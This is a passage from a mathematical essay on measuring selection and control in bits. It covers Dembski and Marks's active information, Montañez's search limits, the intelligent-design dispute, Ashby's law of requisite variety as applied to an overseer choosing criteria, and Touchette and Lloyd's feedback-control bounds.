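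This happens because Dembski and Marks average logarithms. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a space, and a search looks in the left half three-quarters of the time. Its chance of looking in the correct half is 3/4 if the target is on the left and 1/4 if it is on the right, which averages to 1/2, the same as for blind search. But its active information is 0.58 bits in the first case and −1 bit in the second, which averages to −0.21 bits.

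### Averaging over targets

In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) reaches a similar limit by averaging over targets. His paper is about machine learning, but he uses Dembski and Marks's measure of active information and had previously published with them.

He begins with the example of a security team that must protect a large city's landmarks without knowing which one a criminal organisation plans to attack. In his framework, a search problem consists of a space to search, a set of targets within it, and an information resource, such as intelligence reports or training data. The searcher can learn about the targets only through this resource.

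Suppose we fix the search method and the resource. The method then looks in each place with some average probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. If we average over every possible set of *k* targets among *n* places, the chance that a given look hits a target is *k*/*n* for any method. A blind search has the same chance, so *p* = *k*/*n* is both the method's average chance of success and the blind search's chance. By Markov's inequality, the method succeeds with probability at least *q* on at most a fraction *p*/*q* of the problems, and it saves *b* bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of them.

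In the single-target case, the limit follows without averaging. No more than two landmarks can each have half of the guards, and no more than ten can each have a tenth. In general, a searcher with one fixed resource can succeed with probability *q* for at most 1/*q* targets, however large the city is.

This extends the covering inequality to searches that sometimes fail. If the team can receive any of M different reports, it can prepare for at most M/*q* targets. To serve a fraction *c* of N equally likely targets with success probability *q*, it therefore needs

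log₂ M ≥ log₂ N + log₂ *c* + log₂ *q*.

With 2²⁰ targets, half of them served, and a success probability of 1/2, the minimum is 18 bits, one fewer than the 19 needed for certain success.

Montañez says his results don't depend on any assumption about which problems are likely to arise. This is true of the share of problems that favour a given method, because that share comes from counting the problems on a list. But a few problems on the list could account for nearly all those that people meet. Suppose a city has 100 landmarks and criminals only attack the town hall or the station. A team that splits its guards evenly between those two has half its guards in the right place every time, even though its plan is useless for the other 98 landmarks. Montañez recognises this elsewhere in the paper, where he says an expected net gain requires a distribution biased towards favourable problems.

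He also gives a limit that takes such biases into account. The probability of success is at most

(I + D + 1) / *s*,

where *s* is the number of selection bits of the target set under equal weights. I is the mutual information between the resource and the target, which is the number of bits that the resource conveys about the target on average. D measures how predictable the target was beforehand, as the number of bits by which its distribution departs from a uniform one. The extra 1 is an allowance for luck.

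Suppose there is one target among 2²⁰ places, so *s* is 20. If every place is equally likely and the intelligence reports convey 9 bits, the team succeeds with probability at most (9 + 0 + 1)/20, or 1/2. Now suppose there are no reports, but the team knows the target is equally likely to be in either of two particular places. D is then 19, and the formula gives 20/20, which sets no limit. The team can succeed half the time by picking either place. Knowing in advance what kinds of target tend to arise can therefore replace a lot of information about the particular case.

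Montañez applies the formula to a learning program that must label 100 items "yes" or "no" with at most ten mistakes. About one in 2⁵⁶ possible labellings is that accurate (Montañez gives 59 bits, but the terms he lists add up to 56). If all target sets are equally likely and the training data convey 27 bits about the correct labels, the program can succeed at most (27 + 1)/56, or half, of the time.

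### The dispute over conservation of information

Dembski and Marks developed what they call conservation of information theorems as part of the case for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent must have played a part in producing complex living things. Most biologists reject this view and explain the complexity by natural selection and other unguided processes. Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)*, quotes Dembski's view that the information requirements of evolution point to sources beyond evolution and thus, indirectly, to a designer.

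Dembski treats evolution as a search through possible genomes. He argues that if natural selection does far better than blind search, its advantage must have a source, and finding that advantage was at least as hard as the original search.

In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied to an earlier version of this argument, which Dembski made in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. The book relies on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search algorithms that never revisit a point do equally well when averaged over every function that could assign values to the points in a search space.

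Häggström points out that averaging over all functions is the same as picking one at random, with every function equally likely. This is the same as picking the value at each point independently, so the values an algorithm has already seen give it no information about the rest. He compares the algorithm's search to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

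He agrees with Dembski that blind search could never have produced complex organisms. He estimates that a random DNA sequence, up to the length of the human genome, has a chance between 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of encoding one. A criterion that accepted only sequences encoding complex organisms would exert between about 3,300 and 3.3 billion bits of selection.

Häggström objects that in real organisms, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which he calls clustering. If each genome's fitness were independent of every other's, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the entire genome with random letters. Given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive. Clustering allows a process that makes small changes and keeps the improvements to do better than blind search.

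For example, suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches and opens at only one of the 2²⁰ settings. The criterion "opens the lock" exerts 20 bits of selection, whether or not the lock reveals which switches are right. If it gives no sign until all of them are right, a burglar has to try settings one after another, which takes about half a million attempts on average. If it clicks whenever a switch moves into the correct position, he can test the switches one at a time and open the lock after at most 20 tests.

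Both sides can agree that the burglar gets his information from the clicks, but they disagree about whether a lock that clicks is itself improbable. Of all the possible ways a lock could respond to its settings, very few produce clicks that help a burglar. But that makes such a lock improbable only if locks are drawn at random, with every possible way of responding equally likely.

Later critics have made similar objections. *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) quotes a blog called the Metropolis Sampler, whose author argues that scientists judge a model's assumptions by how well the model predicts and describes, not by how far its probabilities depart from uniform ones. The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (2022), argues that calculating a probability requires a good grasp of the possible outcomes and their distribution, which we never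 have for the evolution of complex adaptations. He quotes the biologist Martin Nowak, who says we lack the information to calculate the probability that an eye came about.

Dembski and Marks defend uniform probabilities by appealing to Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no prior information about them. They also published a direct response to Häggström, according to *Häggström* (2007), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb. He answered with the article "Uniform distribution is a model assumption".

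The principle treats every possibility equally, which can amount to a very strong belief about the world. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* observes that a uniform distribution over images makes it almost certain that an image is plain grey, and that a uniform distribution over fitness functions makes it almost certain that fitness has no structure at all. The same problem arises with the dot patterns of the penny stamp. Someone who has seen stamps, or organisms, isn't as ignorant as the principle requires.

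Dembski's other answer applies even if fitness is structured. He accepts that natural selection may work well in a favourable environment, and asks where that environment came from. In his 2022 reply to Rosenhouse, he says that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information" and so can't ultimately explain that information. He has kept to this position. *Nature's Missing Law of Information* introduces a 2025 monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", and describes conservation of information as a method for measuring and tracking information.

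Häggström responds that clustering needs no special explanation, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. One could reasonably ask why nature is like that, but we can't use Markov's inequality to show that a favourable environment was improbable unless we already have a set of possible environments and a probability for each. Applying the argument to the sources of searches, rather than to the searches themselves, still assumes equal probabilities, now for the sources.

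### The average over the candidates

The mathematics in this dispute is mostly sound. The disagreement is over one premise, that the average chance of success over the candidate searches, each weighted by its probability of being chosen, is no better than that of blind search. If the premise is true, choosing a good search takes at least as many bits as the search saves; otherwise, it can take fewer.

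We can separate the two parts of the saving. Let *p* be the chance that a blind search succeeds, *m* the average chance over the candidates, and *q* the chance for the candidate we end up with. Then

log₂(*q*/*p*) = log₂(*q*/*m*) + log₂(*m*/*p*).

Markov's inequality requires only log₂(*q*/*m*) bits to come from choosing among the candidates. The remaining log₂(*m*/*p*) bits are an advantage the candidate set had before anyone chose from it. The table applies this to the four-by-four grid with the target in the bottom right square.

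| Candidate searches | Average chance of success | Chance we want | Bits of choice needed | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Searches A and B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| The 16 searches that each look in one square | 1/16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All probability distributions, equally weighted | 1/16 | at least 1/2 | 15 | at least 3 |

Someone who has only searches A and B can save 2 bits with a 1-bit choice. The average of the two searches already provides 1.41 of those bits, and picking A over B adds the other 0.59. Dembski and Marks would ask how the person came to have such a good pair of searches. This question has practical importance for an overseer, because whoever supplied her criteria may have done much of the selection beforehand. But she doesn't have to repeat that work each time she uses them.

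Whether the premise holds depends on how often samples need each temperature band. Suppose a supervisor's samples are equally likely to need any of the 32 bands, and each card names one band. She needs all 32 cards to serve every sample, and makes a choice of 5 bits each time. In a second laboratory, nine samples in ten need 36 to 37°C. A supervisor there could use that card every time, serve 90% of her samples without making a choice, and still exert 5 bits of selection on the water. If the remaining samples are spread evenly over the other 31 bands, she needs the other 31 cards to serve them too, but she will rarely use them, so her choices will average just under 1 bit.

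## Which term of Ashby's law each count corresponds to

The law of requisite variety relates the variety of disturbances, of the regulator's responses and of outcomes. Ashby proved it with a game played on a table of outcomes. If we draw an overseer's situation as the same kind of table, we can see which terms of the law her choice bits and her criterion's selection bits correspond to.

### The game

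Two players, D and R, can both see this table.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is an *a*. With this table R can always win, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force a *b* every time, or a *c*.

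R has to change its reply with each of D's moves because no column contains the same outcome twice. If R always played α, the outcomes would vary exactly as much as D's moves. Ashby proves the law for tables with this property and gives a larger one as an example. Its rows are reordered here to group those that share an outcome.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k | e | f |
| 3 | m | k | a |
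| 1 | f | f | k |
| 6 | h | h | m |
| 9 | l | n | h |
| 7 | j | d | d |
| 8 | a | p | j |
| 5 | c | q | c |
| 4 | b | b | b |

R chooses one reply to each of the nine moves and tries to produce as few different outcomes as possible. No outcome occurs more than once in a column, and there are three columns, so each outcome can occur in at most three rows. Two outcomes can cover at most six rows, so R needs at least three to cover all nine.

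In general, suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns. Then *m* different outcomes can account for at most *m* × *c* rows. Since every row must have a result, *m* × *c* is at least *r*, and

*m* ≥ *r*/*c*.

If V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, D's moves and R's moves in bits, this becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

This is the law of requisite variety. It gives a minimum, which R can't always reach. In the nine-row table, R can't reduce the outcomes below five. Row 4 contains only *b*, and row 5 contains only *c* or *q*. None of these appears in any other row, so these two rows need two outcomes. The other seven rows need at least three more, because *k* appears in three of them and no other outcome appears in more than two.

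Ashby points out that the law doesn't depend on experiment, so nobody will disprove it by inventing a new machine. He compares it to the theorem that four objects can form a square and three can't. But we can still dispute whether a particular table describes a particular situation.

### Outcomes that repeat within a column

R doesn't always need a different reply to each move. In another of Ashby's tables, the third column is *a*, *a*, *a*, *a*, *b* from top to bottom. If D never plays the fifth row, R can pick the third column every time and always get *a*. R's moves then have no variety, even though D's four remaining moves have a variety of 2 bits.

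To cover such cases, Ashby supposes that each outcome occurs *k* times in a column instead of once. An outcome can then occur in at most *k* × *c* rows, so R needs at least *r*/(*k* × *c*) outcomes. In bits,

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ *k* − V_R.

The online text of Ashby's book has "log V_R" as the last term, but V_R is already a logarithm, so the extra "log" must be a slip. The formula also holds if some outcomes repeat more often than others, as long as *k* is the largest number of times any outcome occurs in any one column. In the example with four moves, *k* is 4 and the minimum is 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 bits, or one outcome.

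The new term, log₂ *k*, covers variety that disappears without any change in R's reply. Ashby contrasts a tortoise's shell with a fencer's parries. The shell contributes to log₂ *k* because it reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance, and the tortoise doesn't have to respond to each one. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with a suitable parry, so his parries contribute to V_R.

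Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" overlooks spontaneous decreases of this kind. Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. The criticism of the slogan is fair, but the formula with log₂ *k* already allows for variety that disappears on its own. The bacterium also acts many times, and with two options at each of 20 moments, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of actions.

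### Criteria as columns

This table is a reconstruction from Ashby's definitions, because he doesn't draw one for an overseer who writes a criterion for an answerer to satisfy. Each row is a set of circumstances the overseer doesn't control, and each column is a criterion she could write. Each cell contains what the answerer delivers for that criterion in those circumstances.

Suppose a housekeeper can tell a cook what to make only by leaving one of four cookbooks on the kitchen table. Her criterion is "a dish from this book". The cook knows 1,024 dishes, and the market can be in any of 1,024 states, depending on the season and the day's deliveries. Without a book, he would make a different dish for each state. Each book contains 16 recipes, four of which appear in all four books. The cook makes whichever recipe in the book best suits the market, and each recipe in a book is the best one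 for 64 states.

Choosing a book takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each book accepts 16 of the 1,024 dishes, so the criterion exerts 6 bits of selection. The table has 1,024 rows and four columns, and *k* is 64. The household therefore gets at least 1,024/(64 × 4) = 4 different dishes, or 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 bits.

The housekeeper may be able to reach that minimum. For each book, there are 256 states of the market in which the cook would make one of the four shared recipes. If these states are different for each book, the housekeeper can check the market each morning and leave the book that will lead to one of those four dishes.

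The housekeeper picks the column, which is R's move in the game, so her choice bits correspond to V_R. The criterion's selection bits correspond to log₂ *k*, because the cook makes the same dish in 64 states of the market when he keeps to one book. The table covers other numbers of books and recipes, assuming that the cook uses all the recipes in a book equally often.

| Books available | Recipes in each | V_D | log₂ *k* | V_R | Fewest dishes possible |
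|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

An extra bit of either kind halves the minimum until it reaches one dish, so the two kinds are interchangeable in the formula, but they depend on different people. The housekeeper can use her 2 bits only if she follows the market and knows how the cook will respond to each book, and she gets the other 6 only if the cook keeps to the book.

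V_R counts only the moves that R makes. If the housekeeper owns four books but always leaves the green one, V_R is 0 and the household gets 16 dishes. If she changes books without looking at the market, the household can get as many as 52 dishes, since the four books contain 52 different recipes. Owning four books lets her contribute up to 2 bits but doesn't guarantee any.

### An overseer who chooses once

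Ashby considers a year in which draughts, sunshine and cold objects disturb a water bath 400 times. These disturbances have 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or 634 bits, and he says the year's responses must be at least as varied for the regulation to be complete. The supervisor hung a card beside the bath and left, and the card stays the same whatever happens. It therefore contributes none of this variety, even though choosing it took 2 bits and it exerts 5 bits of selection, so the thermostat has to deal with all 634 bits.

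Her choice can still count towards V_R if it responds to something she knew before she left. Suppose four kinds of sample arrive at the laboratory, each needing a different one of her four cards, and she reads the label before choosing. Over many days the samples and the cards each vary by 2 bits. The water temperature varies too, but the difference between it and the temperature the sample needs stays the same. Ashby makes this point about a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The searchlight's angle relative to the aircraft stays at zero while it swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground.

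### How closely selection bits match log₂ *k*

In the kitchen, the 6 selection bits were exactly log₂ *k*, because there were as many dishes as states of the market and the cook used all 16 recipes equally often.

More generally, suppose there are N equally weighted outcomes and the answerer always satisfies a criterion that exerts *s* bits of selection. The criterion accepts N/2ˢ outcomes, so its column contains at most that many different ones. If we spread these over *r* rows, at least one of them must occur *r* × 2ˢ/N times or more. Therefore

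log₂ *k* ≥ V_D − log₂ N + *s*.

If there are as many outcomes as circumstances, V_D and log₂ N cancel out, and log₂ *k* is at least *s*.

Selection bits can also fail to reduce the variety at all. Suppose the cook knows 2²⁰ dishes and each book contains 2¹⁴ recipes. Each book still accepts one dish in 64 and exerts 6 bits. But a book now has 16 recipes for every state of the market, so the cook could make a different dish in each state, and *k* could be 1. Someone who saw only the dinners could then work out the state of the market, as the buyer could work out the disturbances from the bad bath's temperature record.

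log₂ *k* can also be larger than the number of selection bits. If the original cook likes onion soup so much that he makes it every night, *k* is 1,024 and log₂ *k* is 10 bits. The book accounts for 6 of them and the cook's taste for the other 4.

### The criterion as the set of acceptable outcomes

Ashby himself instead treats goals as the set of acceptable outcomes, η, which he takes as given before the game starts. A criterion in this role marks some of the cells as successes rather than being a column, and the answerer plays the part of R.

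Suppose that, for any fixed response by the thermostat, including doing nothing, 32 different disturbances would leave the water bath in 32 different one-degree bands. If the supervisor's card accepts one band, the thermostat needs at least 32 responses, or 5 bits. If the card accepts two bands, 16 responses may be enough, or 4 bits.

In general, the outcomes can all be acceptable only if there are at least as many acceptable outcomes as the law's minimum. If |η| is the number of acceptable outcomes, then

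V_R ≥ V_D − log₂ *k* − log₂ |η|.

Each extra bit of selection halves |η| and raises the minimum for V_R by 1 bit. The selection bits of η therefore measure how much regulation the overseer is asking for, which someone or something other than the overseer has to supply. Ashby notes that lowering standards sometimes makes regulation possible, though he calls this "a somewhat trivial solution".

The thermostat's 5 bits are V_R in a table whose columns are the thermostat's responses. In a table whose columns are the supervisor's cards, the cells already include the effect of the thermostat's behaviour. If the thermostat works perfectly, the column for "36 to 37°C" contains that band 32 times, and the 5 bits are log₂ *k*. Ashby accepts that we may have to redraw the boundaries between the parts of a system before his formulation fits. Wherever we draw them here, the thermostat, not the supervisor,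 supplies the 5 bits.

### The criterion as a controller's order

Ashby also considers a version of the game in which a third party, the controller C, decides which outcome R should aim at, and R has to obey. In the nine-cell table, R can carry out any order C gives.

| C's target | R's reply to 1 | R's reply to 2 | R's reply to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | β | α | γ |
| b | α | γ | β |
| c | γ | β | α |

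If C orders *a*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *c*, *a*, the outcomes follow that sequence whatever D plays, and C doesn't need to know what D is doing. Ashby concludes that a perfect regulator gives C complete control over the outcome.

This is a more natural description of an overseer who picks a goal for her own reasons and then leaves. Her choice bits measure how much control she has. In the nine-cell game C has three targets, so choosing each order takes 1.58 bits, and choosing a series of six orders from the 729 possible takes 9.5 bits. Unlike R, which uses its variety to keep differences out of the outcome, C uses its variety to introduce them. The law doesn't require C to have any particular amount of this variety. A controller who orders *a* every time makes no choice and still gets *a* every time.

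The same act can belong to either role. The housekeeper acts as C if she leaves the fish cookbook because she feels like fish, and as R if she leaves it because the market has no meat and she wants to avoid an unfamiliar dinner.

Ashby sets some exercises on a system with both roles, in which C is to transmit 20 bits a second to the outcome. D produces noise at 5 bits a second, but if R did nothing, the outcome would vary at only 2 bits a second. He asks for the minimum capacity each channel needs if C is to have complete control.

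The channel from D to R needs 2 bits a second, because the environment absorbs the other 3 and R has to counteract only what remains. The channel from C to R needs 20, because R must receive C's orders to carry them out.

The channel from R to the environment needs at least 20 bits, because everything C transmits reaches the outcome through R. But 20 can be enough, so the channel does not necessarily need 22, the sum of these figures. In the nine-cell game, R gets 1.58 bits from D and 1.58 bits from C on each play, and combines them into a choice of one column out of three, which is only 1.58 bits. Similarly, when a captain can order any of 360 headings and the current pushes the ship off course, the helmsman adds a correction to the captain's heading, and the result is still one heading out of 360.

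### Is the regulator's variety really selection?

One could argue instead that V_R should be the criterion's selection bits, because a regulator and a criterion both exclude outcomes. On this reading, a regulator must exert one bit of selection for each bit of disturbance it blocks, so an overseer whose criterion rejects all but one outcome in 1,024 could deal with 10 bits of disturbance.

Some accounts of the law encourage this reading. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two versions. One requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. The other limits the "appropriate selection" that anyone can perform to the amount of information available. Ashby adopts the physicist D. M. MacKay's thesis that a quantity of information always corresponds to a quantity of selection. In his exercise about the designer who chooses three resistances,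 he says the answer follows "by the law of Requisite Variety".

However, the example of the resistances can't be used to decide between the two counts, because they are equal there. The designer could specify any combination of values, and specifying one excludes all the others, so the number of bits needed to choose a combination equals the number of bits of selection that result.

The version of the law about appropriate selection seems to concern the choice of a response. The housekeeper has to select the right book for the state of the market, and the information she has about the market limits how well she can choose. Selecting one book from four is a selection of 2 bits, however few recipes the book contains.

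We can test the rival reading by replacing the cook. Suppose the new cook ignores the books and makes a different dish in every state of the market. The green book still accepts 16 of the 1,024 dishes, so the criterion still exerts 6 bits of selection. But all 1,024 dishes are served, so writing the criterion has had no effect on the variety of outcomes.

Suppose the housekeeper hires a checker who throws away any dish that isn't in the green book. In 16 states of the market the household gets a dish from the book, and in the other 1,008 it gets no dinner. The number of different outcomes has fallen from 1,024 to 17, counting no dinner as one of them. If she wants dinner every night and only 16 different dishes, she needs a cook who follows the book.

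The reading works if we treat the housekeeper, the original cook and any checker together as the regulator. They reduce the variety of dishes from 10 bits to 2, and so remove 8 bits, but the housekeeper contributes only the 2 bits she supplies by changing the book.

Ashby's examples also support measuring people by how much they can choose. He says a regulator can't regulate more than its capacity as a communication channel allows, and that capacity depends on how many different messages it can transmit in a given time. The table gives his exercises on this, with the answers from the back of the 1956 edition.

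| Regulator | Channel capacity | Disturbance | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insect whose optic nerve has 100 fibres | 2,000 bits a second | 10 bits a second | The nerve can transmit 200 times as much as it needs to |
| A ship's bridge with a telegraph to the engine room and a wheel | 6.3 bits a second | Not stated, but the crew normally copes | The disturbance doesn't usually exceed 6.3 bits a second |
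| A general receiving reports on ten enemy divisions | 576,000 bits a day | 10 million bits a day | At most a seventeenth of the variety reaches him |
| The same general dictating orders | 360,000 bits a day | 10 million bits a day | Not enough for complete regulation |

An order such as "withdraw across the river" excludes nearly everything else a division might do, so it can exert many bits of selection. That doesn't change the answer about the general, because Ashby counts only how much the general can dictate in a day. Even if the general had perfect intelligence, his orders would leave more than 9.6 million bits a day for his officers or somebody else to deal with.

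Ashby applies the same idea to dictators. He argues that Hitler's power as a regulator amounted to "just 1 man-power", although people commonly said that his control over Germany was total. A dictator can issue a decree that forbids almost everything, but he still has only one person's capacity to take in events and respond to them. Ashby could hardly have arrived at one man-power by counting how much the decrees excluded. He leaves it to the future to test the claim, though it isn't obvious how anyone would, and says that its chief virtue for now is that it is "exact and uncompromising".

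### Few outcomes and good outcomes

V_O measures how many different outcomes occur, regardless of whether anybody wants them. A thermostat that always keeps the bath at 90°C reduces V_O to 0 bits, just like one that always keeps it at 36.5°C. The checker who threw away most of the dinners also made the outcomes less varied, mainly because the household usually went hungry.

Having enough variety also doesn't mean that a regulator can reach a particular goal. Ashby's table with the column *a*, *a*, *a*, *a*, *b* has five rows and four columns. R can force an *a* or a *d* every time. It can get a *b* in only some of the rows, and it can never get a *c*, because the table contains none. The variety of D's moves and the variety of R's moves don't depend on which letter R wants.

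Even if we know which individual outcomes are good, we may not know whether the overall result is good. Ashby compares someone who wins on one of three lottery tickets with someone who stands trial three times for murder and is acquitted once. Each has one good outcome and two bad ones, but only the first has done well.

The amount of variety also depends on how we describe the outcomes. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks only gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler finds whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar, so he can satisfy any of them by serving sherry to the men and gin to Mrs B. The outcomes then have a variety of 1 bit if we describe them by the drink he serves, but 0 bits if we describe them by whether the guest is satisfied. If he served everyone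 whisky, the variety would be 0 bits on both descriptions, even though none of the guests would drink it.

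## How much of the choice is informed by the situation

Suppose the housekeeper rolls a four-sided die each morning to decide which cookbook to leave on the table. She uses all four books equally often, so her moves have a variety of 2 bits, the same as if she had matched the books to the market. But her choices now make the dinners more varied instead of less. To distinguish random choices from matched ones, we have to measure how much the choice of book depends on the state of the market.

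### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity is the average of −log₂ *p* over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value:

H(X) = Σ *p*(x) log₂(1/*p*(x)).

The supervisor's average of 1.75 bits for four unequally likely cards was an entropy. The entropy H(X) of a variable X with M possible values is log₂ M if the values are equally likely and less if some are more likely than others.

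The *conditional entropy* H(R|D) is the average uncertainty about R that remains once we know D. The *mutual information* between D and R is the amount by which knowing one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other:

I(D;R) = H(R) − H(R|D) = H(D) − H(D|R).

For both housekeepers, H(R) is 2 bits. Knowing the state of the market doesn't help predict the die roll, so for the first housekeeper H(R|D) is also 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. The state of the market determines the second housekeeper's book, so H(R|D) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. A third housekeeper might check only whether there is any fish, which is true in half of the states, and then toss a coin to choose between two fish books if there is or two meat books if there isn't. Her mutual information is 1 bit.

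### The law in terms of entropy

Ashby proves his law a second time using entropies, in a section that he says readers can skip at first. D and R are the moves of the disturbance and the regulator, as before, and E is the outcome. The proof needs one condition, which is that somebody who knows R's move is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

This replaces the rule that no outcome occurs twice in a column. If we know the column and each of its rows has a different outcome, the outcome identifies the row, so the two entropies are equal.

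The uncertainty about D and R together is the same whichever we learn first, so

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

By the condition, putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can't make the right-hand side smaller:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).

The right-hand side is now the uncertainty about R and E together, which is never more than H(R) + H(E). Therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R),

and since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information,

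H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

(The last line of the proof in the online text has the uncertainty in E given D where H(R|D) should be. The sentence after it makes sense only with H(R|D).)

The regulator can therefore reduce the outcome's entropy by at most the information its moves carry about the disturbance. If R's move depends on D alone, H(R|D) is 0 and the minimum is H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as the law stated in varieties. Any randomness in R's moves raises the minimum. Ashby also allows for disturbances that partly die away on their own. If H(E|R) can fall short of H(D|R) by up to K bits, the minimum becomes H(D) − K − I(D;R), where K corresponds to log₂ *k* in the table.

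An animal can only counter a disturbance that it has some information about. This helps explain why higher organisms have sensitive skins and why, in play or curiosity, they often take in more variety than they immediately need. Ashby says this might look like a paradox, because variety is what threatens them.

### An overseer with 1,024 criteria

In a hypothetical example, the overseer faces one of 1,024 equally likely situations, numbered from 0 to 1,023 in order around a dial. She has 1,024 criteria, numbered in the same way. The outcome is the number of steps clockwise from the criterion she writes to the situation she is in. For any one criterion, every situation gives a different outcome, so the condition holds and K is 0.

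If she picks a criterion at random, her choice takes 10 bits, but none of them are useful. Every outcome is equally likely, and the outcome's entropy is 10 bits, the same as if she had always written the same criterion.

Now suppose she has a 3-bit gauge that shows which eighth of the dial the situation is in, and she picks at random from the 128 criteria in that eighth. Over many occasions she still uses all 1,024 criteria equally often, so her choice takes 10 bits, but only 3 of them carry information about the situation. If she can see the situation exactly and always writes the criterion with the same number, the outcome is always 0 and all 10 bits carry information about the situation.

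| How she chooses | Choice bits | I(D;R) | Minimum H(E) | H(E) on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| At random within the eighth that the gauge shows | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7.72 |
| The first criterion in the eighth that the gauge shows | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| The criterion with the same number as the situation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The criterion numbered 1,023 minus the situation's number | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

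The overseer in the third row uses only eight criteria but does better than the overseer in the second row, whose 7 random bits do harm because they add variation to the outcome.

In the last row, the overseer's criterion depends entirely on the situation, and anyone who saw it could work out what the situation was. But she is using the wrong rule, and removes only 1 bit. So mutual information is itself only an upper limit on what she achieves. Choice bits are a looser one, because

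I(D;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ M.

An overseer with M criteria can therefore contribute at most log₂ M bits to regulation. She contributes that much only if she uses all the criteria equally often, lets the situation determine which one she uses, and has the right rule for matching criteria to situations. The mutual information also can't exceed the information she gets about the situation, so the overseer with the 3-bit gauge would be limited to 3 bits even if she had a million criteria.

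Some recent restatements of the law come close to this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do, and applies the law to the second. The available mappings from what the system senses to what it does can restrict its effective variety. This distinction handles the housekeeper who owns four books and always leaves the green one. The housekeeper who rolls a die will use all four, so for her we also have to require that the choice depend on what she senses.

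*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, replaces the mutual information with the capacity of the regulator's channel. Capacity is the most information the channel could carry, so this gives a lower minimum, but one can calculate it without observing what the regulator does. The paper concludes that even a perfect regulator must leave in the output whatever disturbance exceeds the capacity. That is too strong without a term for K, since a tortoise's shell has no channel and still prevents most blows from having an effect.

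### Control with and without feedback

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), arrived at a similar limit by asking how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a physical system. They compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system's state, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller observes the state first and lets its action depend on what it finds, which is feedback. Their result is

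ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's action. ΔH_closed is the reduction in the state's entropy when the controller uses feedback. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any controller with the same actions could get without feedback. I(X;C) is the information the action carries about the initial state.

In their simplest example, a controller can either leave a two-state system alone or reverse its state. The system could be a coin under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails. If the controller doesn't look, the coin still has 1 bit of entropy afterwards, whether or not it was turned over, so ΔH_open is 0. A controller who looks can turn the coin over only when it shows tails. The coin then always ends up heads, and 1 bit of information has removed 1 bit of entropy.

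Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), analyze a controller whose sensor is sometimes wrong. If the sensor misreports the coin 11% of the time, it conveys about 0.5 bits of information. The coin then ends up as tails 11% of the time, so its entropy falls by the same amount, from 1 bit to about 0.5 bits.

They also prove that without feedback, always repeating some single action does at least as well as any random mixture of actions. An overseer who can't observe the situation therefore gains nothing, in terms of entropy, from having more than one criterion.

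The 2004 paper's proof of the main result takes only a few steps. Consider just those occasions on which the controller takes some particular action *c*. On those occasions it does the same thing every time, exactly like an open-loop controller, except that it faces a narrower range of initial states. It can't remove more than ΔH_open from whatever entropy those states have. Averaging over all the actions gives

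H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open,

where X′ is the state afterwards. H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and H(X|C) is H(X) − I(X;C), so

H(X′) ≥ H(X) − ΔH_open − I(X;C).

This is Ashby's inequality with the initial state as D, the action as R, the final state as E and ΔH_open as K.

### The no-feedback term and a fixed criterion

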